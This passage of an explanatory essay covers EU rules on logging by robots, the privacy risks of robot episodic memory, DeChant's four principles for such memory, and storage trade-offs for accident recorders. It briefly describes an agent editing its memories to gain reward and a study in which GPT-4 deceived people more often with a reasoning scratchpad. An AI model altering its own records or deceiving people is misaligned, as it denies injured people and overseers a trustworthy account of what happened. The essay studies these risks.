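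These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates. A model on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

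A robot is high-risk only if its AI serves one of the listed uses, or if the robot belongs to a regulated product group and meets further conditions, including an independent safety assessment. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) adds that the amendments removed AI in products under the Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. This affects most factory robots and many warehouse and office robots.

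Those robots have recording duties under the Machinery Regulation itself, Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. The table compares the two laws.

| | AI Act, Article 12 and related duties | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots covered** | Robots with high-risk AI, such as some medical robots | Most industrial robots and many professional service robots |
| **What the system must record** | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Interventions in safety software and new versions of it; for machines with self-evolving behaviour, also data on safety-related decisions |
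| **How long** | At least six months | Five years for software versions and interventions, one year for decision data |
| **Plain-language report** | Not required | Not required |

A product's legal classification depends on its purpose. The exoskeleton's makers designed it for rehabilitation, which would probably make it a medical device, but a version for warehouse work would normally count as machinery. Home robots are harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a robot that tidies bedrooms may or may not count as such an appliance.

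Neither law was written for someone in Rose's position. The Machinery Regulation requires logs only so that a national authority can check whether the machine meets the safety requirements, so these provisions don't entitle an injured person to see them. The AI Act requires the provider to tell the organisation using the system, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. Neither law requires the robot to report what happened in ordinary language.

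### The household in the record

A recorder on a robot in a home would help investigators, but it would also record the people who live there. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, warns that one member of a household could use a robot's memory to spy on another. Companies could search the memory for commercially valuable information, and governments could search it for evidence of political activity.

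Visitors have even less control. After one user complained, the robot ARMAR-7 learned to remember whom it had met, but the people it met had no say in this. A company may also refuse to release such data. In 2017, Amazon declined to give police the data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. Salvini and colleagues discuss this case as a matter of the owner's privacy, but an injured person could face the same refusal.

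Leaving out images and sound would protect privacy, and sometimes an investigator would lose little. Under the draft standard, a robot records the state of its Wi-Fi connection in four characters, which could have revealed the fault in Rose's flat without pictures of her. But if a robot has mistaken a medicine bottle for hand cream, only an image can show the mistake. Nobody can know before an accident which kind of data the investigator will need.

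Letting the owner decide what matters doesn't solve this problem. The memory by Bärmann and colleagues learns from complaints what to keep, so it could delete the details of an accident overnight, before anyone noticed an injury. Owners are likely to complain when a robot forgets where it left the keys, but are unlikely to when it forgets a dropped connection.

### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes four principles for episodic memory in AI agents, including robots:

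1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly, as with video or text, or through accurate summaries and answers.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The memories should be separable from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories once it has formed them.

The third principle makes the second possible, since nobody can cleanly delete an event whose traces are spread throughout a neural network. The fourth protects accuracy, because an agent rewarded for performance it reports from memory could get more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work.

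DeChant acknowledges some tension between the second and fourth principles. The agent might also be able to use a function that lets the user delete memories. Deletion by the user is also a problem for investigators, because the user may have caused the accident. In a shared home, one resident might delete evidence another needs. In a later essay, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, DeChant allows that authorities, rather than users, might sometimes control the memories. This could preserve evidence, but it would give more power to governments, which DeChant also lists as a threat to privacy.

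DeChant suggests that users could add memories of episodes a robot never experienced, as examples to follow or avoid. Unless the system labels them clearly, the robot could report them as its own past, and an investigator could mistake them for real events. The first principle also allows compressed memories that people can read only through summaries. If the original data are gone, nobody can check whether those summaries are accurate.

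A practical objection is that separable memories may be less useful to an agent than memories that are part of its network, and DeChant leaves open how much ability the agent would lose. DeChant also acknowledges that some people may find the risks speculative, because many have not appeared in deployed systems. The paper's evidence on deception comes from an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory, so the result is weak evidence of how a robot that remembers months of housework would behave.

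The memory by Bärmann and colleagues conflicts with the fourth principle, because a language model rewrites its summaries and chooses which details to delete. Any memory with limited storage has to lose something, but the agent doesn't have to choose what. The ethical black box overwrites its oldest entries in order, whatever they contain.

A home robot could therefore have two stores. It would answer questions from a memory that the owner can correct and prune. A separate recorder would keep everything for a short, fixed period before overwriting it, and neither the owner nor the robot could edit it. Someone would still have to decide who may open the recorder and who can stop the overwriting after an injury. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) doesn't settle either question. In that paper, Winfield called the standard incomplete because it specifies only the data and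 their format.

### One day of work, three kinds of record

The robot that knocked over the medicine bottle at 10:42 illustrates the choice of what to keep. The table assumes an eight-hour day, with raw data of ten images a second from one camera and an event log with one entry every two seconds. The sizes come from the draft standard's examples, in which a camera image takes 307,200 bytes and an entry for a small wheeled robot takes about 230.

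| What remains | Approximate size | What a later reader can verify | What the reader can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw data** | 88 gigabytes | What fell, and whether the robot picked up the tablets, if the camera had a clear view | Why the robot moved its arm that way, unless it also stored its decisions |
| **Event log** | 3.3 megabytes | Where the robot was, when its arm met resistance, and which label it gave the object | Whether the label was right |
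| **Summary only** | A few kilobytes | What the robot told its owner | Whether any of it is true |

Storage is no reason to throw away the event log. At 3.3 megabytes a day, a year of entries would take about 1.2 gigabytes. Compressed video would take much less space than separate images, and a humanoid's log would be larger than a small wheeled robot's, but the log would still be far smaller than the raw data. The log can also omit images and speech, so it reveals less about the household, though it still shows when the robot entered each room.

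Raw data are the hardest to keep for long because they take up the most space and intrude most on privacy. The robot could save one minute of images around each contact, emergency stop or lost connection and let the rest expire. Ten such clips would take 1.8 gigabytes, instead of 88 for the full recording. This works only for events that the software detects, so the robot would also need to keep the full recording for a day or two. An owner who found a tablet under the bed that evening could still ask what had happened at 10:42. If the owner found it a month later, the only records would be the log and the robot's statement that the bottle contained hand cream.
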